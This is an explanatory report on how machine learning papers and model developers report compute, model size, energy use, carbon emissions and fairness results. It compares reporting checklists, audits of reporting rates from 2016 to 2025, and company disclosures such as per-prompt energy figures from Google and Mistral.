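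Companies can't lower their SCI by buying offsets or renewable energy certificates, which keeps the score closer to the emissions of the software itself. A version for AI accounts separately for those who develop a model and those who use it. Both versions express emissions as a rate, so a developer whose rate fell by half while usage tripled would report a better score even though its total emissions rose. People who cite the Jevons paradox worry about this pattern.

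ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) adopted the general SCI specification in 2024 as ISO/IEC 21031. They also define PUE in ISO/IEC 30134-2. In 2025 they published ISO/IEC TR 20226, a technical report on the environmental sustainability of AI systems, which provides information but doesn't set requirements.

These documents standardize the definition of PUE and the rate for software in use. They don't settle whether a paper should count things such as failed runs, idle servers or experiments that led nowhere as part of a research project. For Olmo 3, that choice changes the compute by a factor of more than five, far more than CodeCarbon's typical underestimate of 20 to 30%.

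### The documents side by side

In the table, "required" means authors must answer a question on the subject, though they may answer no. "Requested" means authors may ignore the request, or the document is a voluntary guideline or a proposal. The fairness entry covers any request about groups, from discussing risks to reporting separate results. ICML and ICLR don't appear because they don't collect answers to a checklist.

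| Document | Compute | Model size | Energy | Carbon | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 checklist | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent | Requested (discussion) |
| ACL Rolling Review checklist | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Requested (discussion) |
| AAAI 2026 checklist | Required (hardware only) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Henderson's impact statement | Absent | Absent | Requested | Requested | Absent |
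| Climate performance model card | Requested | Absent | Absent | Requested | Absent |
| Recommender-system questions | Requested | Absent | Requested | Requested | Absent |
| Chiu's five metrics | Absent | Absent | Requested | Requested | Absent |
| Model cards (2019) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Requested (results by group) |
| Datasheets for datasets | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Requested (groups in the data) |
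| TRIPOD+AI | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Requested (results by group) |
| REFORMS | Requested | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MLPerf Power | Absent | Absent | Requested | Absent | Absent |
| AI Energy Score | Absent | Absent | Requested | Absent | Absent |
| SCI for AI | Absent | Absent | Requested | Requested | Absent |

CVPR, the main computer vision conference, also required a form on compute with each paper submitted to its 2026 meeting. A later section covers the form and its effects.

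None of the three conference checklists in the table has an entry for energy or carbon, and the documents that include them are voluntary. A conference could close much of this gap with little extra work for authors. Those who already report total GPU-hours and chip type would only have to add the location and average power for a reader to estimate the emissions.

The climate card has no entry for kilowatt-hours either, but a reader can calculate them from the hours and the power in watts, which even the minimum version includes.

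No document in the table covers both fairness and energy. An author who wanted to report everything would have to combine at least two, such as Chiu's metrics for energy and carbon with a model card for results by group, and then add the compute and parameter count. Fernandez and colleagues also want a full life cycle assessment, and none of these forms has a section for one.

Model size appears in only one row, where ACL Rolling Review asks for the number of parameters without distinguishing total from active ones. For a mixture-of-experts model such as gpt-oss-120b, an author could report 117 billion (total) or 5 billion (active), so the form would need to include both.

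## How many published papers report these figures?

Most evidence on how many papers report these figures comes from audits, in which researchers read a sample of papers or search them with software. Six audits cover papers from 2016 to 2025. Between about 15% and 57% of papers gave some information about compute, depending on the year and on what the auditors looked for. The share reporting energy or carbon never reached 10%.

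### Early counts by hand

Henderson and colleagues drew 100 papers at random from NeurIPS 2019, replacing any that had no experiments. They used software to search for words such as "gpu-hours", "nvidia", "watts" and "co2", then read the passages it found, since a word like "power" can refer to electricity or to a statistical test. They also looked for figures that the search had missed.

Of the 100 papers, 46 named the hardware, 45 gave a running time and 17 gave some measure of computational complexity, such as FLOPs, compute time or the number of parameters. One measured energy, and none gave a carbon figure. A paper counted even if it gave the information for only one of its experiments.

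At this sample size, the margin of error is about ten percentage points for hardware and running time and about seven for complexity. No paper in the sample reported carbon emissions, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 3%, so carbon reporting was rare in 2019 but not necessarily absent.

Hershcovich and colleagues checked 100 random papers from EMNLP 2021 for the items that later went into their climate performance model card, counting borderline cases as reported. Of these papers, 28% gave the time spent on training or tuning, 13% published the trained model, 3% gave the location of the computers, and none gave energy use or emissions.

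Henderson's team accepted any running time, including the time a finished model takes to process an example, whereas Hershcovich's team counted only training and tuning time. The 28% therefore doesn't mean that reporting had declined since NeurIPS 2019.

Few readers could fill the gap themselves, because an estimate of emissions also needs the location, which only 3% of the papers gave.

Hershcovich and colleagues also searched all the deep learning papers at the main language conferences from 2016 to 2022 for set text patterns. The share of papers that this search identified as publishing their models rose from about 1% in 2017 to just over 4% in 2022. Human readers had found 13% in 2021, partly because they gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. The pattern search is therefore better evidence that the share rose than of how large it was.

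Henderson's team attributed the low numbers partly to the work involved, since authors had to research power grids, read power data from their chips and combine several tools. Hershcovich's team blamed a lack of simple guidelines and awareness. By 2021, free trackers had removed much of the work of reporting, yet no paper in the EMNLP sample reported energy or carbon, which favours the second explanation.

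### Hardware and compute in recent papers

The longest series comes from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which covers 13,921 papers from the main programmes of three language conferences, ACL, EMNLP and NAACL, from 2020 to 2025. The team split each paper into short chunks and used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to list the GPUs that its authors had used. They left out introductions and related-work sections, which often describe other people's hardware.

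Of these papers, 49.6% named a GPU model precisely enough for the team to look up its specifications, and 38.5% also gave the number of GPUs. A phrase like "GPU servers" did not count. The share that named a model rose from about 30% in 2020 to 57% in 2025, and the share that also gave the number rose from about 15% to 49%. Because the team used the same method for every year, this is the best evidence that papers now report more about their hardware.

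At EMNLP 54.8% of papers named a model, compared with 50.2% at ACL and 31.1% at NAACL. Rates hardly differed between types of author. After allowing for year, conference and topic, papers with an industry co-author were 0.9 percentage points less likely to name a GPU, with a margin of error of about 3.6 points.

Readers can't work out how much compute was used from a hardware description alone, since "eight H100 GPUs" could mean 8 GPU-hours or 8,000. Chen and colleagues took 240 papers that reported their GPUs, 15 from each conference in each year, and checked the passages about hardware for any sign of consumption, such as running time, number of runs or token count. They found such information in 92 of the 240 papers (38.3%), but it was too varied to convert into a common unit such as GPU-hours.

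The 38.3% applies only to papers that named their GPUs. If it holds for all such papers, about 19% of the papers in the collection (0.383 × 0.496) name a GPU and give some indication of how much it was used. That figure is probably a little low, because a paper may give its running time in another passage.

Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, found lower rates. Foundation models are large models, trained on broad data, that others adapt to many tasks. The team used keywords such as "large language model" to select 5,889 foundation model papers from the 34,828 papers that eight conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. They added rejected or withdrawn submissions to one of the conferences, ICLR, for a total of 6,517. They then used GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, to extract the details.

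About 16.5% of the papers gave the number of GPUs, 24% gave the type and 13% gave a running time for inference. The published share for GPU type is 16.8% in one sentence and 24.2% in a later one. The higher figure is more plausible, because Chen and colleagues also found that more papers named the GPU type than gave the number used.

Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers. For 140 of these papers, the team could compare the number of GPUs stated in the paper with the number the author gave in the survey. The numbers matched for 39% of the papers, while the author had used more GPUs than stated for 46% and fewer for 15%. Respondents explained that they had left some experiments out of the paper, or had used several set-ups and described only the one behind most of the results. Authors who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually open, so the mismatch could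 be larger among those who did not respond.

In 2026, McGinness and colleagues covered the largest single conference, using Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to analyze all 5,285 main-track papers from NeurIPS 2025. They chose this small model after a trial on 200 papers. About 40% of the main-track papers gave some information about the computing resources their methods used.

In the same audit, about 40% of papers used language models, and 24% used only open ones with a known number of parameters. The other 16% or so used at least one model whose size is secret or unknown, often running on a company's servers. Their authors can't name the GPUs or count the active parameters. They can report how many tokens they sent and received, but an audit that looks for GPU names would miss this.

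### Energy and carbon in 2025

For the position paper that proposed five standard metrics, Chiu examined 1,000 papers from ICML 2025 and found that 57.3% gave "compute metadata", 9.0% gave energy data and 5.9% gave carbon data. The slides give two different figures for papers that gave all three, 1.4% (14 papers) in the bar chart and 1.8% (18 papers) in the text beside it.

The opening of the slides also gives the share of ICML 2025 papers that report their carbon footprint as only 1.8%, but the chart and the text beside it both give 5.9%. The 1.8% is almost certainly the share of papers that gave all three kinds of data, so quoting it as the carbon rate understates Chiu's result by a factor of about three.

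Even the 5.9% looks doubtful, because at least 41 of the 59 papers with carbon data lacked either energy data or compute metadata. Authors normally calculate emissions from energy, and the common trackers print both, so the two should usually appear together. The count may include papers that discuss carbon without measuring their own emissions. Machine learning papers about chemistry or climate use words like "carbon" and "emissions" to describe their subject, and "energy" has a technical meaning in some kinds of model. The slides don't give Chiu's criteria for counting a paper.

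McGinness and colleagues found a much lower rate at NeurIPS in the same year. About 1% of papers, or roughly 50, addressed their carbon footprint or any other environmental impact, and those papers had no standard way of reporting power use or CO2.

McGinness used a broader definition than Chiu, counting papers that discussed environmental impact without giving a number, yet found a rate six times lower. The two conferences attract similar papers, so the venue probably explains little of the difference. Either Chiu's method accepted passages that were not reports, or McGinness's software missed short statements in long papers, or both. Chiu's 1.4% to 1.8% for papers with all three kinds of data is close to McGinness's 1%, so 1% to 2% is the safer estimate for papers that give an emissions figure a reader could check.

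*Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models* found that the share of models on the Hugging Face hub with reported emissions had also stalled.

### Did compute reporting triple?

Chiu compares the ICML 2025 results with Henderson's from NeurIPS 2019 in a chart, and writes that reporting of compute metadata grew from 17% to 57.3%. The 17% is the share of papers that gave a measure of computational complexity. Henderson's team counted hardware and running time separately, at 46% and 45%.

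If Chiu's "compute metadata" covers the type of GPU or the running time, the comparable 2019 figure is at least 46% of the 100 papers. It could be much higher, because some papers may have given a running time without naming their hardware. Reporting would then have grown by at most 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10, and may not have grown at all.

The slides don't define the term, so they can't settle the comparison. McGinness's result suggests that Chiu used a broad definition. NeurIPS has asked authors about compute in its checklist since 2021, and a loosely worded question there produced a rate of 40%. It would be surprising if 57.3% of ICML papers in the same year met the much narrower standard that Henderson used to get 17%.

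Hardware reporting has probably grown, since Chen's figures for language conferences nearly doubled in five years using the same definition throughout. Reporting of energy and carbon has probably also grown from almost nothing, but any estimate of the increase depends on how reliable Chiu's count is.

### Why the rates differ

Four audits of papers from 2024 or 2025 found compute reporting rates from 16.5% to 57.3%. Much of this spread comes from differences in what they checked for, which could be a GPU model, the number of GPUs, the computational cost or compute metadata. "We trained on A100 GPUs" passes Chen's test for a GPU model but not for the number of GPUs. "Training took two days" fails both, but would probably pass McGinness's test.

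The percentages also depend on which papers are counted. Henderson's team replaced papers without experiments, so its percentages describe only experimental papers. McGinness and colleagues included a "not applicable" option in their software for such papers but published the result as a share of all papers. If a fifth of NeurIPS papers had no experiments, 40% of all papers would be 50% of the papers with experiments. Chen's collection includes papers whose experiments all ran through a company's service, and counts them as not naming a GPU.

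The largest uncertainty comes from using language models to read the papers. In McGinness's trial of eight models, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had twice the odds of answering "yes" that the strongest Gemini model had, and Gemini 3 Flash had half. Those ratios are averages over all the questions. If they held for a question that the strongest model answers "yes" for 40% of papers, the other two would answer "yes" for 58% and 25%. The choice of model alone could therefore produce a spread nearly as wide as the one between the published audits.

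McGinness's team avoided the outliers and chose a model that agreed closely with the strongest ones. But agreement between models is weak evidence when few papers discuss the topic in question. If two models each flag 10 of 1,000 papers as discussing sustainability, and no paper is flagged by both, they still agree on 980 papers, or 98%. Having people read the papers that either model flagged would be a better test of the 1% figure.

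Hao and colleagues compared their software, GPT-4o mini, with two researchers who read the 312 papers from the survey. The researchers found the number of GPUs in 172 papers, and the software found it in 116. If the software missed the same share of figures, about a third, across the whole collection, the true rate would be about 24% instead of 16.5%. This correction is rough because the surveyed papers were unusual. Even by the software's count, 37% of them gave the number of GPUs.

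The prompt's wording may explain part of the shortfall. It listed GPU types such as the V100, A100 and RTX 4090 but not the H100, which was already in use by 2024. It also specified inference time, so the software probably missed many training times. The software found GPU hours in only about 32 of the 312 papers, whereas the human readers found them in 249. The human count is imperfect too, since the software found GPU types in about ten more papers than the readers did.

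Chen and colleagues did the most thorough check. Two people labelled the same 120 papers and almost always agreed on whether a paper described its hardware. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 95% of the GPU names in 400 labelled papers, and 92% of the names it returned were right. However, most of the 400 were EMNLP 2025 papers whose authors had stated in the conference checklist that they reported such details, so the test shows that the software works on papers with clear hardware statements. It is less informative about papers from 2020, when authors gave fewer details and no public checklist pointed to them.

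Chen's team also tested GPT-4o mini, which found 84% of the GPU names when given only the relevant passages. Its worse results in Hao's study may therefore be due more to having to read whole papers and answer 18 questions at once than to the model itself.

Even a perfect reader could find only what authors chose to print. A compulsory form such as CVPR's avoids that limit.

### Compute, acceptance and citations

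Hao's and Chen's teams collected hardware data mainly to find out whether papers with more compute do better. The answer also matters for reporting, because authors who used little compute might not report it if they expected reviewers to favour larger experiments.

The typical paper in both studies used few GPUs. The accepted papers in Hao's study used a median of four, although a few huge projects raised the mean to 46. GPU counts did not differ significantly between universities and companies, and only papers about pretraining used significantly more than the rest. In Chen's study, the share of papers with one or two GPUs fell from 49.5% in 2020 to 35.9% in 2025, but only 11.7% of the 2025 papers that gave a number used nine or more.

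Newer chips accounted for much of the growth. Chen and colleagues multiplied the number of GPUs by each chip's peak speed, and the median rose from 91 trillion operations per second in 2020 to 1,248 trillion in 2025. This measures the size of the machine, so using the same GPUs for an hour or a month gives the same figure.

There is limited evidence on how computing resources relate to paper acceptance. In their introduction, Hao and colleagues associate greater GPU access with higher acceptance rates at eight conferences. But they could compare accepted and rejected papers only at ICLR, the only one of the eight that published its rejected and withdrawn papers. The accepted papers had more GPUs, more computing speed and larger teams on average, but the distributions for accepted and rejected papers were very similar.

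The comparison probably overstates any difference between accepted and rejected papers. From 751 rejected or withdrawn papers, the team removed 123 that also appeared as accepted papers at another conference in the collection. This took out some of the strongest rejected papers, which would make the rest look less like the accepted ones. Also, nearly all the rejected papers came from 2024.

Chen and colleagues ranked papers from 2020 to 2023 by the total peak speed of their GPUs. In each year, the top fifth had 84% to 90% of all the computing speed but only 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. If hardware made no difference, the top fifth would have about 20% of the citations and awards. It therefore had an advantage in citations, but a small one compared with the difference in resources.

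Among papers with the same year, conference, topic and team size, ten times as much computing speed went with a citation rank 3.5 percentile points higher. Hardware explained less than 0.5% of the variation in citation rank. With a different ranking, from the database OpenAlex, the difference was 1.3 points, which could be due to chance.

The number of GPUs was a more consistent predictor than their age. Ten times as many GPUs went with 1.7 times the odds of an award, whereas newer chips were not clearly associated with awards. Hao and colleagues found the reverse for citations, which correlated modestly with the number of GPUs and more strongly with total speed. They compared institutions without adjusting for topic or reputation, so Chen's estimates deserve more weight.

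Both studies are observational, so hardware may not cause the extra citations. Well-known laboratories have more GPUs and also attract more citations, and some papers gain citations because their authors released a large model that others use. When Chen's team controlled for authors' earlier citations and institutions, the estimate for computing speed fell only slightly, from 3.1 to 2.7 points. Even if hardware caused all of the remaining 2.7 points, an author with four GPUs would be at only a small disadvantage to one with forty.

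Neither study tests whether stating compute helps a paper in review. Both measure compute from papers that state it, and Chen's collection contains only accepted papers.

### Fairness

None of these six audits counted how many papers report results by group or give a fairness metric. The closest evidence comes from Birhane and colleagues, who found no mention of justice in the influential papers they read. Those papers date from 2019 or earlier, and a paper could report error rates for men and women without mentioning justice.

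Fairness reporting is harder to audit than hardware reporting. Software can search for the name of a GPU model, but group results appear under many headings, including "demographic", "dialect", "skin type" and "age band". The word "fairness" also appears in papers about sharing a network's capacity between users. An auditor would have to read the results tables and decide whether a single accuracy figure for a general-purpose language model on a bias benchmark such as BBQ counts as reporting fairness.

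The auditor would also need to choose which papers to include. A paper on faster matrix multiplication has no groups to compare, so a low rate of fairness reporting across all NeurIPS papers would partly reflect their topics. It would be more useful to calculate the rate only for papers that test a system on data about people, and to report separately how many of those had group labels available.

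Fairness reporting is easier to audit in clinical prediction papers, because every such model makes predictions about patients. An auditor can check each paper against the subgroup item in TRIPOD+AI, and can separate papers that only describe the patients' age and sex from those that give the model's accuracy for each group. Counting papers that only describe the patients would overstate fairness reporting, just as counting papers that name a GPU overstates the reporting of compute.

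### Uptake by quantity and year

The table gives no figure for model size because Henderson's team counted parameters together with FLOPs and compute time, and the other auditors didn't publish a separate count. Only Chen's two pairs of figures use the same method in different years, so the other rows can't show a trend on their own.

| Quantity | Year of papers | Papers audited | Share reporting it | Audit |
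|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 2019 | 100, NeurIPS | 46% | Henderson and colleagues |
| GPU model | 2020 | ACL and EMNLP | About 30% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPU model | 2022–2024 | 6,517, eight conferences | 24% | Hao and colleagues |
| GPU model | 2025 | ACL, EMNLP and NAACL | 57% | Chen and colleagues |
| Number of GPUs | 2022–2024 | 6,517, eight conferences | 16.5% | Hao and colleagues |
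| GPU model and number | 2020 | ACL and EMNLP | About 15% | Chen and colleagues |
| GPU model and number | 2025 | ACL, EMNLP and NAACL | 49% | Chen and colleagues |
| Any running time | 2019 | 100, NeurIPS | 45% | Henderson and colleagues |
| Training or tuning time | 2021 | 100, EMNLP | 28% | Hershcovich and colleagues |
| FLOPs, compute time or parameters | 2019 | 100, NeurIPS | 17% | Henderson and colleagues |
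| Computational cost, in any form | 2025 | 5,285, NeurIPS | About 40% | McGinness and colleagues |
| "Compute metadata" | 2025 | 1,000, ICML | 57.3% | Chiu |
| Model size, counted separately | – | – | No figure | – |
| Energy | 2019 | 100, NeurIPS | 1% | Henderson and colleagues |
| Energy | 2021 | 100, EMNLP | 0% | Hershcovich and colleagues |
| Energy | 2025 | 1,000, ICML | 9.0% | Chiu |
| Carbon | 2019 | 100, NeurIPS | 0% | Henderson and colleagues |
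| Carbon | 2021 | 100, EMNLP | 0% | Hershcovich and colleagues |
| Carbon | 2025 | 1,000, ICML | 5.9% | Chiu |
| Any environmental impact | 2025 | 5,285, NeurIPS | About 1% | McGinness and colleagues |
| Compute, energy and carbon together | 2025 | 1,000, ICML | 1.4% or 1.8% | Chiu |
| Results by group or a fairness metric | – | – | Not counted in these audits | – |

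## What do developers disclose about the models they release?

Most people who use a model rely on the documents its developer publishes with it, usually a model card or a longer technical report, and never read a conference paper about it. No reviewer checks these documents, and nobody can reject a release because a field is empty. A dozen or so large companies write them, as do thousands of people who upload models to Hugging Face.

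### Model cards on Hugging Face

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found in *What's documented in AI?* that 32,111 of the 74,970 models hosted on Hugging Face on 1 October 2022 (43%) had a model card. These models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The team searched the cards for key words, such as "CO2" for the section on environmental impact, to see which sections developers had filled in.

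| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

The 2.0% figure overstates how many developers thought about emissions, because 542 of the 639 cards with an environmental section carried standard text from Hugging Face's automatic training tools, AutoNLP and AutoTrain. A person had apparently written something on only the other 97, or 0.3% of all cards.

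Results by group were rare too, although the team didn't count them. Evaluation sections tended to give one figure for the whole test set. Bias came up mostly under limitations, often as a general warning that the training data might be biased.

*Exploring the Carbon Footprint of Hugging Face's ML Models*, by Joel Castaño and three colleagues, used the emissions field in each model's metadata instead of the text of the model cards. By March 2023, 1,417 of 170,464 models (0.8%) had an entry in that field. The monthly share peaked at 3.12% in October 2021, soon after the first entries appeared, and was 0.62% in the last month studied. The statistical test could not distinguish a decline from no change, so the authors describe the share as stalled.

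AutoTrain had filled in 1,293 of the 1,417 emissions entries. Excluding those, fewer than one model in a thousand reported emissions. The tool mostly trains small models, and the median entry was 4.69 grams, so the reports cover a tiny part of the platform's emissions. At least one large entry looks wrong. The study lists BLOOM at 4.01 kg, but the narrowest estimate for its training run is 24.7 tonnes.

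The more recent *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a higher figure for compute. Over 90% of the 100 Hugging Face model cards it examined covered "compute requirements", while only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model reaches its outputs. A card can probably satisfy the compute category by naming the GPU needed to run the model, without disclosing how much compute training used.

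Liang and colleagues also tested whether better model cards attract users. A co-author employed by Hugging Face wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team uploaded 26 cards in one week of November 2022 and 16 the next. They then compared the models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the uploads with those of 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

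In the first batch, of 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% for the comparison models. In the second, of 16 models, they rose by 29%, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, while the comparison models showed no significant change. The authors suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell on 24 November, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models went through it too, so the study has one null result and one positive one. It tested documentation in general and can't show whether a line on energy or fairness would attract or repel anyone.

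### What the large companies publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 indicators of openness about their flagship model, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies. Nine of the indicators concern compute: the amount used for the final run, the amount including research and development, the training time, the hardware, who provided it, how the company divides compute between its teams, and the final run's energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

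IBM and the business software company Writer earned all nine points. No other company earned more than four, and the average score was 26%. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about environmental impact. Among the large American technology companies, only Meta disclosed any information about it. Meta reported that training Llama 4 emitted 1,999 tonnes of CO2e by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method, which credits its purchases of renewable energy.

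A company that rents its computers can earn a point without disclosing a number if it states that it lacks the figure and names the supplier that has it.

The index has no separate indicator for bias, but Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) cover it in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* They scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, rating each on seven subjects, including bias and environmental costs. A report got 0 if it left the subject out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results. The table combines the two studies for the companies that appear in both. Its last two columns average several releases by each company.

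| Company and flagship model | Downloadable? | Compute points (of 9) | Model information points (of 4) | Bias reporting (0–3) | Environmental reporting (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, R1 | Yes | 4 | 3 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Yes | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | Yes | 2 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | No | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | No | 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
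| OpenAI, o3 | No | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Mistral, Medium 3 | No | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

The gap in disclosure between downloadable and closed models is widest for "model information", which covers basic facts such as size and architecture. Anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters, so a developer gains nothing by hiding them. OpenAI's model card for the downloadable gpt-oss-120b gives its total and active parameters to the nearest ten million, but the company earned no points for model information on its closed model o3.

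Google makes a similar distinction for emissions, which users can't measure themselves. The company reported 1,248 tonnes of CO2e for training its downloadable Gemma models (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025, *Misinformation by Omission*), but Wan and colleagues found nothing on the environmental impact of building Gemini 2.5.

IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, with $4 million for data processing and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches, post-training and its experiments, and the final pretraining run. The final run was therefore 20% of IBM's total, while the company Writer attributed about 80% of its cost to compute for the final run. These figures add to the evidence that the final run's share varies too much for outsiders to guess.

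The pattern has continued in 2026. McGinness and colleagues report that developers almost never disclose the number of active parameters in proprietary models. Smaller developers often disclose far more, as the reports on EngGPT2 and the Indian mixture-of-experts model described earlier show. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers rarely report results on responsible AI benchmarks for frontier models, the most capable ones. Desai and colleagues found that commercial releases that include a bias result often give only accuracy on BBQ.

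### Less disclosure than before

In 2025, Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 notable models, released from 2010 to early 2025, by how their developers disclosed environmental impact. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer gave a figure for energy or emissions, even a rough estimate, and as indirect if the developer published the training compute or the model itself, so that others could estimate the impact.

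Before 2019 no developer gave a direct figure, though indirect estimates were possible for 17% of models. Direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell as companies began to sell access to models without describing them. By the first quarter of 2025, developers disclosed nothing of either kind for most of the notable models.

OpenRouter is a service through which software developers reach many companies' models. Of its 20 most used models in May 2025, one, from Meta, had a direct figure and three had indirect ones. Models with no disclosure processed 84% of the tokens. OpenRouter's customers are mostly programmers, so the share for the general public could differ, though ChatGPT's models are closed as well.

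The transparency index fell in the same period, from an average of 58 points in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop comes from changes in how companies were scored. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators, and only seven companies submitted a report, down from 14 the year before, so the team scored the other six from public documents. Much of the rise in 2024 had come from facts that companies published for the first time through their submissions.

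Some companies disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs gave its training compute (6 × 10²³ FLOPs), energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kWh) and emissions (2 to 300 tonnes) in 2024, but none of these in 2025. Meta submitted a report in both years, but its score fell by 29 points.

Reuel and colleagues used the same grading scheme every year, which makes their trend easier to trust. Their average score for environmental reporting, weighted by the number of models in each quarter, fell from 1.7 in 2022 to 0.2 in the first three quarters of 2025. The score for bias fell from 0.9 to 0.6, although it recovered to 1.1 in the third quarter of 2025. The early figures cover only 17 models, but the environmental drop is too large for the small sample to explain.

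Their best-known result, that developers' reports averaged 0.77 out of 3 and outside evaluations 2.64, needs more caution. The team looked up developers' reports whether or not they mentioned the seven subjects, so many scored zero. It found the outside evaluations by searching for work on those subjects, so hardly any could score zero. The gap shows that good outside evaluations exist, but it doesn't show that outsiders are three times as thorough. Outsiders also can't report compute or energy in developers' place, because they have no access to the logs.

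### Why companies withhold size, and how outsiders estimate it

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing the safety implications of large models and competition. A rival that knows the number of active parameters can estimate what each answer costs to produce, and so how far the company could cut its prices. Wan and colleagues likewise suspect that companies treat their investment in compute as an advantage to protect. IBM and Writer have stayed in business while publishing such figures, but neither is competing to build the most capable model.

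Developers' silence about bias and their reduced disclosure of emissions have causes other than competition. In September 2025 Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit organizations that develop models. One person at a company called the environment "a touchy subject" and said firms avoid making themselves look bad on it. Another said that bias received reasonable attention but was not a priority, and that the political climate led the company to play it down. The same person said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect the business or satisfy a regulator. Others described practical obstacles. For example, some data centre operators won't reveal a building's location, which a developer needs to look up the grid's carbon intensity. Ten interviews are too few to show how common each motive is.

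Outsiders who want to estimate a model's energy use or emissions have to assume its size. McGinness and colleagues assume 50 billion active parameters for leading models, then convert FLOPs into emissions using Nvidia's published figures for energy per operation and the average carbon intensity of the American grid. At that size, the rule of thumb for inference gives 100 trillion FLOPs for a 1,000-token exchange. An H100 running at its peak and drawing 700 watts would take a tenth of a second and use 0.02 watt-hours. At 10% of its peak speed and the same power, it would use 0.2 watt-hours.

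Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's GPT-4o has about 100 billion active parameters and estimated that a typical ChatGPT prompt uses 0.3 watt-hours, as summarized in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025). Assumptions about model size differ by a factor of two, while a guess about how busy the chips are can change the result tenfold. A company that published only its parameter count would therefore leave the larger uncertainty, chip use, unresolved.

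When developers don't disclose how much energy their models use, poorly supported estimates spread. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that a ChatGPT request uses 3 watt-hours, ten times as much as a Google search. In 2023 the chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told Reuters that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then multiplied 0.3 watt-hours, the energy use of a search according to a 2009 Google blog post, by ten. The chairman had no connection with OpenAI, and the search figure was 14 years old. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use, 53 repeated the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with a search.

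### Energy per prompt

In 2025 three companies published figures for single requests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that an average ChatGPT prompt uses about 0.34 watt-hours, but did not explain what that figure included. Google and Mistral published their methods with their figures.

Elsworth and colleagues, all at Google, measured the power supplies of the machines that served the Gemini app. They added up the energy over at least a day and divided it by the number of prompts. For May 2025, they report 0.24 watt-hours for the median text prompt:

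| Part of the system | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Google's and others' AI chips while working | 0.14 |
| Processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 |
| Machines kept idle in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 |

The measurement includes more than most published tests do. Counting only the working chips in the most efficient tenth of data centres would have given 0.10. The reported figure leaves out training, the networks that carry the prompt and the user's device. It covers only text, not images or video.

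To get its median energy per prompt, Google calculates the average for each of its models, ranks the models from lowest to highest, and reports the average of the model that serves the middle prompt. Suppose 60% of prompts went to a light model averaging 0.24 watt-hours and 40% to a heavy one averaging 2. The published median would be 0.24 watt-hours but the mean would be 0.94, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would underestimate total energy use almost fourfold. Google chose the median because a few very heavy prompts distort the mean, which is reasonable for describing a typical user. But the climate impact depends on the total, and to calculate that a reader needs the mean and the number of prompts, neither of which the paper reports.

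The definition also affects Google's claim that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to busier machines. They discuss smaller models as one of the causes. If the app starts sending most prompts to a smaller model, the median can drop sharply while the heavy prompts use as much energy as before.

Google reports 0.03 grams of CO2e per median prompt, including 0.01 grams for making the hardware. The estimate uses the market-based factor of 94 grams per kWh. With Google's location-based factor for the same year, 345 grams per kWh, the total would be about 0.09 grams. The water figure, 0.26 millilitres, covers cooling at the data centre but not the water that power stations use.

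*Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025), from the French company Mistral AI, presents a life cycle assessment carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency and checked by two other consultancies. A 400-token reply from Mistral's assistant, Le Chat, emits 1.14 grams of CO2e, uses 45 millilitres of water and consumes minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony, a scarce metal that analysts use as a reference unit.

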